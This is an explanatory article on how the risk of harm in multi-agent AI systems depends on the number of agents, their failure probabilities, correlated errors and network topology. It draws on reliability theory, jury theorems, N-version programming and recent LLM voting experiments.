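# How the Safety of Multi-Agent Systems Changes with the Number of Agents and Their Connections

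## What is counted as a failure, and what kind of guarantee is sought

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that each make their own decisions and can affect what the others do or know. Examples include warehouse robots, automated traders and teams of AI coding assistants. Engineers mostly test such agents one at a time, but the people who rely on them care about what the whole group does. Researchers on multi-agent safety therefore try to work out how the chance that a group does harm depends on the chance that each member does, the number of members and who communicates with whom. Much of the theory comes from older fields such as reliability engineering, distributed computing and the study of epidemics. Recent work often concerns agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

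Suppose a company tests one such agent and finds that it commits a harmful act, such as deleting a customer's records, on one task in a thousand. The company accepts that rate and deploys a thousand copies, which send one another messages and share files. Let N be the number of agents and p the per-agent failure probability, which is the chance that one agent, acting alone, violates the safety requirement on one task. Here N is 1,000 and p is 0.001. If all the copies take on the same task and fail independently, the chance that at least one does harm is about 63%. If the copies all fail on the same tasks, the chance is only 0.1%, but all thousand do harm when it happens. If one agent's mistake can mislead its neighbours, the company cannot calculate the chance from its test, because it never tested how the agent behaves when a neighbour makes a mistake.

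Several institutions have warned that the safety of a system cannot be inferred from the safety of its individual agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observed that developers test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact. They argued that errors acceptable in one agent could compound in a network, and that even capable agents that faithfully serve their owners can produce disastrous outcomes together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In August 2026, much the same team, at Australia's Gradient Institute, wrote in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that failures "do not decompose across individual agents",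 so an organisation has to govern the whole system and not only its members (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned that study and issued it as the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute.

These reports give good reasons not to assume that a system is safe because its parts are, but they don't estimate how often that assumption fails. Hammond and colleagues note that designers might also make a group more robust than its members. There is still little experience from deployment. When the Gradient Institute consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, it found few organisations deliberately connecting agents to one another, with coding tools as the main exception.

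### Agents and the links between them

An agent is a program, robot or LLM instance that observes, decides and acts. For LLM agents, Reid and colleagues require a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Two running copies of one program count as two agents because each has its own context. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a structured call between programs, or a file that both agents read and write. A designer who maps only the messages will miss links through shared files.

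The interaction graph, or topology, is the network of agents and the links showing who can affect whom. An agent's degree is its number of links. A few standard graphs recur throughout the literature. With no links, every degree is zero and the agents are entirely separate. In a chain, the agents stand in a line, so the two at the ends have degree 1 and the rest have degree 2. Joining the ends makes a ring, where every degree is 2. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it, so in a star of a thousand agents the centre has degree 999 and the rest have degree 1. A tree branches without forming loops, like an organisation chart. Chains and stars are also trees, but the word usually implies several levels of hierarchy. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other, which takes 499,500 links for a thousand agents, compared with 999 in a chain,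 star or tree. With a thousand agents, a message needs 999 steps to travel the length of a chain, but at most two to cross a star.

Links can also run one way. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on how private data leaks between four to six LLM agents, draws a link from one agent to another when the second sees the first one's output. An agent's incoming and outgoing links must then be counted separately. A graph's name can be misleading. In the "chain" used in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent reads the answers of all the agents before it. With 15 agents, that makes 105 one-way links, compared with 14 in a plain chain, where each agent reads only the answer of the one just before it.

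Even an exact graph does not fully describe a multi-agent system. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) describe a system of LLM agents by its graph, a schedule of which agents respond in each round, and the rule that combines their responses into one decision. They replaced the answers of chosen agents with biased ones and compared the results with an undisturbed run. Other agents often changed their decisions while the final output stayed the same, because the combining rule absorbed the changes. An auditor who checked only the final output would have missed these changes.

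### Three criteria of system failure

A multi-agent system fails when the system as a whole violates its safety requirement, and whoever sets that requirement has to decide how many agents must fail for the system to count as failed. The threshold can be one agent, which suits irreversible acts such as publishing a password. It can be a majority, which suits agents that vote on a single answer. It can also be some other fraction, which suits populations that can tolerate some misbehaviour, such as a market with a few bad traders.

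The choice can reverse the effect of adding agents. The table gives the chance of system failure on one task when p is 0.001 and the agents fail independently.

| Number of agents | At least one fails | A majority fails | More than a tenth fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 334 | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 |
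| 9 | 1 in 112 | below 1 in a trillion | 1 in 112 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | below 1 in a trillion | 1 in 22,300 |

Going from one agent to five makes a harmful act by at least one agent five times as likely, and a wrong majority 100,000 times less likely. In the last column, the tenth agent cuts the risk about two-hundredfold, because one failure is more than a tenth of a group of nine, but a group of ten needs two failures to exceed a tenth.

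Something similar happens in the protocols that let a group of servers agree on a shared record. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, calculated the reliability of these protocols assuming that each server fails with probability 1%. For PBFT, a protocol designed to withstand servers that send false messages, adding a fifth server raised the chance that the group never commits conflicting records from 99.94% to 99.9990%, but lowered the chance that the group keeps working from 99.94% to 99.90%. Whether the fifth server made the system safer depends on whether the operator is more worried about conflicting records or a stalled service.

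The majority column also assumes that the votes are counted without error. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give the vote counter its own failure probability. If the counter and each of three agents err once in a thousand tasks, the system fails slightly more often than one agent would alone. In their experiment, three LLMs of very unequal quality read chemical hazard statements from saved web pages. A majority vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. They scored an answer as correct only if it matched the official European record, which is the right standard because agents can agree on something false.

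### What a guarantee consists of

An example of a complete probabilistic guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, the chance that at least one of 50 agents commits a harmful act on tasks like those in the test is below 5% if the agents fail independently. This specifies an event (at least one harmful act among 50 agents), a source of randomness (the draw of tasks), a bound (5%), a confidence level (99%) and an assumption (independence). If any of these is left out, the guarantee can be read in several ways.

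The source of randomness is the easiest to overlook. Tasks vary, and their mix affects the failure rate. Tunctürk and colleagues set the mix themselves, with 20% of substances carrying one hazard statement and 80% carrying several. An LLM also adds randomness by drawing each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, hold the prompt fixed and bound the chance of harm over that sampling alone. They criticize earlier estimates for covering only the variation between prompts.

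Which agents are faulty can also depend on chance. Some protocols choose their participants at random and so risk choosing too few reliable ones. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) contrasts this with a group of AI validators that all follow the protocol correctly but endorse the same mistake because they share data, tools or model ancestry. Random selection does not help much against such shared mistakes.

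For a single agent these distinctions hardly matter. A failure rate of 0.001 may mean that the agent always fails on one particular task in a thousand, or that it fails on any task one time in a thousand. If a tester runs each task once, the tally looks the same. When a thousand copies work on the same task, the chance that at least one fails is 0.1% under the first reading and 63% under the second, as in the company's case. A majority vote removes almost all the risk under the second reading but none under the first.

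Confidence differs from the probability of harm because it describes the testing procedure. At 99% confidence, the procedure gives a false bound at most one time in a hundred. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, mention a form of contract for LLM agents that separately specifies a minimum probability that the agent keeps to the contract, a confidence in that figure, and a window of k steps over which that probability applies. The window matters because small risks add up over time as well as over agents. If one agent with p = 0.001 works through 693 independent tasks, it is slightly more likely than not to do harm at least once.

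An estimated failure probability can depend more on assumptions than on data. In the hazard-statement experiment, the best model made no errors in 90 runs. Treating the runs as independent, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated its failure probability at between 0.05% and 3.6%. But the runs covered only nine substances, each submitted ten times. When the researchers counted each substance once, the upper end rose to 33.5%.

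### Proofs, tests and worst cases

Bounds also differ in how they are justified. A proof derives the bound from a mathematical model of the system. The bound is certain for the model, but its reliability for the real system depends on how well the model matches it. The method of Nazeri and colleagues is unusual because the mathematical model is the LLM itself, with its exact probabilities for every next token. Their algorithm follows some of the possible answers to a prompt, picks out the harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The true chance of harm cannot be lower than that sum, so the result needs no confidence level, though it does depend on the classifier or person that decides which answers are harmful. Because the sum is only a lower bound, it can show that an LLM is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe enough.

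An upper bound on the failure rate usually comes from tests. The tester draws a sample, counts the failures and computes an interval that contains the true rate with the chosen confidence. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions that requires independent draws but no knowledge of the system's internals. By their formula, a tester needs about 5,300 answers, all harmless, to place the chance of harm below 0.001 with 99% confidence.

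Designers of distributed systems have traditionally offered a worst-case guarantee instead, without probabilities. They prove that the group meets its requirement as long as no more than f members fail, whichever members those are. This is the strongest kind of guarantee against an adversary who can choose which members fail, but it doesn't cover more than f failures. Frank and colleagues object that in practice any number of machines can fail, so designers still have to consider the probability of exceeding f. Their example is Raft, a widely used protocol for servers that may crash but do not send false messages. A group of three servers can tolerate one failure, and a group of five can tolerate two. If each server has a 1% probability of failure, they calculate that the group of three works correctly with probability 99.97% and the group of five with 99.9990%. Both figures assume independent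 failures, but Frank and colleagues stress that real failures cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Probabilistic guarantees for LLM agents are still scarce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers specify and check agent safety, recommends stating each requirement as a maximum probability of violation, but only one study in its corpus addressed safety in probabilistic terms. Bensalem and colleagues derive such bounds for a single agent with several layers of safeguards, and call the extension to many agents "the most important unfinished business" in their field.

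## Agents that fail independently

Two agents fail independently if learning that one has failed on a task does not change the chance that the other fails on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that agents can violate this condition without ever communicating, because shared evidence can mislead all of them at once. Independence is still the usual starting assumption because it lets an engineer calculate a group's risk from p and N alone.

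### At least one failure

One agent gets through a task without doing harm with probability 1 − p. If N agents fail independently, these probabilities multiply, so all N get through safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001, this is 9.5% for a hundred agents and, as in the company's case, 63% for a thousand. When Np is small, the result is close to Np because two agents rarely fail on the same task. For a hundred agents, Np is 10%, slightly above the exact figure. For a thousand, Np is 100%, too far above 63% to be a useful estimate.

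Np is still an upper limit on the chance that at least one agent fails, even when failures are not independent. Np is the average number of agents that fail per task, however the failures are related. Each task with a failure adds at least one to the total number of failures, so the share of such tasks cannot exceed Np. Mathematicians call this the union bound. When agents have different failure probabilities, the sum of those probabilities replaces Np. In *Odds Law*, a theory of how to build reliable systems out of unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves the same bound for a task whose stages must all succeed, and adds that the whole can never be more reliable than its weakest stage. For ten agents with p = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure therefore lies between 0.1% and 1%. For a thousand agents it lies between 0.1% and 100%, and narrowing that range requires knowing how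 the failures are related.

The union bound also shows designers that p ≤ ε/N is enough to keep the chance of any failure at or below ε. By this rule, a company that wants to keep that chance to 1% with a thousand agents needs each agent to fail at most once in 100,000 tasks. Assuming independence would raise the allowed p only from 0.00001 to 0.00001005. Showing that the agents meet this target with 99% confidence takes about 530,000 harmless answers by the formula of Nazeri and colleagues, a hundred times as many as for a target of 1 in 1,000. The rule can be much stricter than necessary. If all thousand agents always failed on the same tasks, a p of 1% would be enough.

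### The fraction of agents that fail

As a group of independent agents grows, at least one failure becomes almost certain, but the fraction that fails becomes easier to predict. The table shows both effects for p = 0.001. Its last column gives the chance that more than twice the expected fraction fails.

| Number of agents | Expected failures | At least one fails | More than 0.2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
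| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost certain | below 1 in a trillion |

The reason is that unlucky and lucky agents partly cancel out. The number of failures has an average of Np and a standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, of √(Np(1 − p)). A hundred times as many agents produce a hundred times as many failures on average, but only ten times the scatter. A group of 1,000 typically has 1 failure, give or take 1. A group of 100,000 typically has 100, give or take 10, so the failing fraction stays close to 0.1%, which is an example of the law of large numbers.

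If 100,000 agents issue refunds and wrong refunds can be reversed, the operator can plan for 80 to 120 corrections per round of tasks and will usually be right. A steady average helps little when the agents' actions are irreversible.

### Majority votes

Majority voting works because of the same concentration. If p is below 1/2, the failing fraction of a large group settles near p, so fewer than half of the agents are wrong and the majority is right. For a group of any odd size, the chance that the majority fails is the binomial sum

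Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), for k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents fail, and the rest of each term is the chance that those agents fail and the others do not. With p = 0.1, the sum is 2.8% for three agents, 0.86% for five and about 0.03% for eleven.

The sum is exact, but it hides how the risk depends on N and p. A simpler limit comes from an inequality that the statistician Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved for independent quantities. Count each failing agent as 1 and every other agent as 0. The expected total is Np, so for a majority to fail, the total must exceed its expected value by at least N(1/2 − p). By the formula in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, the chance of such an excess is at most

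exp(−2N(1/2 − p)²).

With p = 0.1, each additional agent lowers this limit by about 27%. The limit can be far above the true risk of error. At eleven agents it is 3.0%, a hundred times the true figure, and a designer who relied on it to get the risk below one in a million would use 45 agents where 23 are enough. With three agents and p = 0.001 it is 22%, far above the 0.1% risk of using one agent alone. The limit is useful for showing how the gap between p and 1/2 affects the number of votes needed, which Aksu derives to grow with the inverse square of that gap. To guarantee an error below 1%, the formula requires 15 agents at p = 0.1 but more than 900 at p = 0.45.

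The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the underlying result in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. Condorcet's jury theorem states that as the group grows, the majority's chance of error falls toward zero if each voter's chance of error, p, is below 1/2, and rises toward one if p is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, group size makes no difference. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list five conditions: the voters choose independently, they are equally competent, a simple majority decides, exactly one of the two options is correct, and each option is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one.

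Two agents added to a group with an odd number of members can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote with the minority. They then either correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one, and corrections are (1 − p)/p times as common. At p = 0.1 that ratio is nine. It falls below one when p exceeds 1/2, so 1/2 is the dividing line above which each added pair makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With p = 0.6, a single agent is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of eleven 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

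Some of Condorcet's conditions can be relaxed. Owen and colleagues proved that the members of a very large group need not be equally competent, provided their average failure probability is below 1/2. This can fail in small groups. In one example, one member is always right and the other two are each wrong 72% of the time. The average failure probability is 48%, but the majority is wrong 52% of the time because the two weak members can outvote the perfect one. The choice also need not be between only two options. Aksu showed that with many possible answers, voting works as long as the correct answer is more popular than each wrong one. Agents that are right only 40% of the time can therefore form a reliable group if their errors are spread over many answers.

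Dropping the assumption of independence weakens the guarantee much more. If five agents are each wrong on a fraction p of tasks on average, they cast an average of 5p wrong votes per task. A wrong majority needs at least three wrong votes, so the majority can be wrong on at most 5p/3 of tasks. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) proves this limit for a vote among five predictors, with no assumption about how their errors are related. For p = 0.001, the limit is 1 in 600 tasks, compared with an error rate of 1 in 100 million if the agents were independent. In larger groups the limit rises towards 2p, so a vote can be almost twice as unreliable as its average member. The limit is weaker still if a question has several correct answers, because the voters who are right may split between them. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes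 a lemma that gives a limit of 3p for up to two correct answers.

Running the same model again may gain nothing. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a study in which LLMs imitated individual voters, Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can also protect a long task in which every step has to be right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If an LLM got each move wrong with probability 0.001 and nothing corrected its errors, the chance of a perfect run would be less than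 1 in 10^455.

The researchers used new agents for each move, all running the same model. Each agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and answered with the next move and the position it would produce. New agents were added until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. The system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, because early experiments had suggested that such answers came from confused reasoning.

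The lead k needed for a given reliability follows from a classic gambling problem, in which two players bet until one is ruined. Suppose, as the worst case, that all errors on a step favour the same wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

which for small p is close to p^k. With p = 0.001, every extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run at k = 2 and 99.9% at k = 3. At k = 4, the system could complete a billion steps with the same 99.9% reliability. The required lead thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The cost stays manageable too, because most steps end after the first k votes and only the disputed ones need more.

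Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, and all million moves were correct. In their calculations, they had assumed that errors were independent and equally likely at every step. Before the run, they tried 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and found none that went wrong both times. With an error rate near 1 in 1,000, each trial would contain about ten errors, so they would have noticed if exactly the same steps had failed both times. But the test could easily have missed a handful of unusually hard steps among the million.

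The full run did contain such steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two steps. The researchers found many more such steps when they included overlong and badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed some of the excess. One step took 18 votes to settle, which would almost never happen, even in a million steps, if each vote had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The correct answer won, but the researchers acknowledged that on other tasks a single such step could ruin the whole run.

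The independence assumption seems to hold better for some tasks than for others. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, used it to predict how often a series of LLM agents would correctly reconcile a ledger of 20, 50 or 100 transactions. The observed success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. That is accurate enough for choosing between designs, but a million-step task would need far more precise predictions.

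In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which the voting method usually fails even though the solution takes fewer than 200 moves. They used nearly the same procedure, requiring a lead of three votes but not discarding suspicious answers. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step, few enough for voting to work. They then tested Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a line. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 on each side, which takes 168 moves, the success rate with voting was only 16%. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces.

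On those moves Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins 77% of votes decided by a lead of three and 98% of those decided by a lead of ten. The average error rate would not show this problem. If the model failed 60% of the time on one of the 168 moves and never on the rest, its average error rate would be 0.36% per move. If every move had that error rate, voting with a lead of three would complete the puzzle 99.999% of the time, but with all the errors on one move it succeeds only 23% of the time.

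Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions that started from different positions, which raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. They also found that different models mostly struggled with different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the errors that copies of one model repeat.

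## Failures with a shared cause

Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that the model uses to compute its answers, so a question that misleads one copy usually misleads the others. Random sampling can make the copies answer differently, but apparently seldom on the questions they get wrong. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 LLMs approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions, and ran each model several times. They estimated how strongly errors coincide on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always occur together. For repeated runs of the same model, the median was 1.00, and a majority vote among three runs was hardly better than one run.

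Models from different developers also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests three possible reasons: the models learn from much the same internet text, go through similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and have similar architectures. The figures probably overstate the shared flaws, because forecasters who are equally uncertain also have correlated errors. For example, two people who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors.

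*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, two models with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of one benchmark's questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions. Across the larger set of models, the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors.

### Tasks that are hard for everyone

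Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common but the task. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that fail on task x. If an engineer picks two of these programs at random, both fail on task x with probability θ(x)², because the picks are independent. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that both fail is

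average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

where p, the average of θ, is the failure probability of one program. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only when every task is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. This holds for the average pair. Two particular programs may happen never to fail on the same task.

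Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, compared with 25% for independent coins. The effect is much larger for rare failures. Suppose agents never fail on 99% of tasks and fail 10% of the time on the other 1%. Then p is 0.001, as in the company's case, but two agents fail together on 1 task in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independent agents would.

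A designer who assumes that programs fail independently will build too small a group. Eckhardt and Lee describe a case where about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. A single program fails on 1 input in 5,000. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 programs, but a calculation that assumes independence gives five.

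In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two cases, eight of the 27 failed together.

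Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers did not prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single application, and that it showed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

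Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, had thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from ambiguity.

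Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that a group's majority failed 131 times per million cases on average, compared with 387 for a single program. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the majority would have failed less than once per million cases on average.

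### The common-shock model

A model with one extra number is enough to show what a shared cause does to the company's thousand agents. On each task, with probability ρ, all agents share one outcome: they all fail with probability p, and otherwise they all succeed. With probability 1 − ρ, they succeed or fail independently. Each agent taken alone still fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is exactly ρ. For N agents,

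chance that at least one fails = ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)^N),

chance that all fail = ρp + (1 − ρ)p^N.

The table gives both for N = 1,000 and p = 0.001.

| Failure correlation ρ | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | practically never |
| 0.01 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

In every row, one agent fails per task on average. As ρ rises, the same number of failures occurs in fewer tasks. At ρ = 0.1, an operator who must avoid even one harmful act is slightly better off than with independent agents, but one who relies on the agents to back one another up is far worse off. A disaster that would practically never happen with independent agents happens once in 10,000 tasks.

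Majority votes become less reliable in the same way. With ρ = 0.1, the majority in a group of three fails on 1 task in 9,700 instead of 1 in 334,000, and in a group of a thousand it still fails on 1 in 10,000. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared outcome, which adding votes cannot correct.

### The effective number of voters

A common way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent agents would be as good as N correlated ones. The answer comes from the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If every pair of agents has failure correlation ρ, the fraction of agents that fail has variance

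p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

For independent agents the variance is p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives an effective number of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The effective number of agents never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. A thousand agents with ρ = 0.1 have an effective number of 9.9, so the fraction that fails varies from task to task about as much as it would with ten independent agents.

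*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine LLMs from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. But differences in difficulty,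 as measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%.

The effective number matches only the variance, so it can badly misstate the chance of an extreme outcome. The table compares ten independent agents with two models in which failures are correlated. The first is the common-shock model at ρ = 0.1. The second is the earlier example, in which agents fail 10% of the time on the hardest 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Both models have p = 0.001, a correlation of about 0.1 and, for a thousand agents, an effective number of about ten.

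| | Common shock, 1,000 agents | Hard tasks, 1,000 agents | Independent, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 57% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| More than 5% fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A majority fails | 1 in 10,000 | practically never | below 1 in a trillion |

An engineer who replaced the thousand agents in the common-shock model with ten independent ones would underestimate the chance of a harmful act by a factor of 57 and entirely miss the risk of a wrong majority.

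### The limit of a large majority

Aksu uses a latent failure rate to determine when more votes can remove the risk of a wrong majority. On each task, this rate, q, is the probability that an agent fails given everything the agents have in common, such as the difficulty of the task or a false statement in their shared training data. Once q is fixed, the agents fail independently, so Condorcet's theorem applies with q in place of p. As N grows, the chance of a wrong majority therefore approaches the probability that q exceeds 1/2.

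In the hard-task example, q is never more than 10%, so this limit is zero and a large enough vote removes nearly all the risk. In the common-shock model, q equals 1 with probability ρp, so the risk cannot fall below ρp, which is 1 in 10,000 in the company's case. Correlation makes the risk fall more slowly as agents are added to a majority vote, but it prevents the risk from approaching zero only if some tasks mislead more than half of the agents.

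Adding agents can even do harm if q exceeds 1/2 on some tasks, as it did on the hardest moves of Checkers Jumping. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case with easier and harder inputs in which the best number of programs is seven. Adding programs up to seven improves the vote on the easier inputs more than it worsens it on the harder ones, but beyond seven the losses are larger.

To estimate the floor for real models, Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden score with a shared part and an individual part, both following the bell-shaped normal distribution. If r is the correlation between the hidden scores of two agents, the floor is

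Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below z. The correlation r is usually higher than the correlation ρ between the failures themselves. For openly available models from different families, Li and Hai measured an average r of about 0.6. At that value, a committee of unlimited size whose members are each wrong 20% of the time is still wrong 14% of the time. The measured correlations varied widely from pair to pair, and the middle 90% of them would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.6, the formula gives a floor of about 1 in 30,000. That figure is less trustworthy, because Li and Hai measured r on tasks where errors are common and nobody knows whether it is the same for rare ones.

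### The chance that every agent fails

The joint failure rate β is the share of tasks on which every agent in a group fails. Developers more often report the correlation between pairs of models, which is easier to estimate. Chen (2026) uses a three-agent example in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to prove that pairwise figures cannot determine β. The table shows how often a given number of agents fail in two possible systems. When only some of the agents fail, each agent is equally likely to be among them.

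| Agents that fail | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3/4 |
| Two | 3/4 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 1/4 |

In System A, a given agent fails on two-thirds of the tasks where two agents fail, so it fails on half of all tasks. In System B, it fails on a third of the tasks where one agent fails and on all of those where three do, which also comes to half of all tasks. Any two agents fail together on a quarter of tasks in both systems, as they would if their failures were independent. Testing the agents singly and in pairs would therefore show no difference between the systems. Yet β is zero in System A and 1/4 in System B, and a majority vote is wrong on 75% of tasks in System A and 25% in System B.

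The same ambiguity exists when failures are rare. If three agents have p = 0.001 and a correlation of 0.1, each pair fails together on about 1 task in 10,000. β is zero if the three pairs fail on different tasks, and about 1 in 10,000 if they always fail on the same ones.

β limits how much a company can gain by combining several models. A majority vote returns an answer that at least one of the models gave, and so does a router, a program that picks one model to answer each question. If every model is wrong, the output is wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. The argument doesn't apply to a system that can produce an answer none of its models gave, for example by merging the correct parts of several failed attempts.

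Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems that all the models had answered. On 17 of them, every model was wrong, so β is 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6% alone, so picking a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would add only about 11 percentage points.

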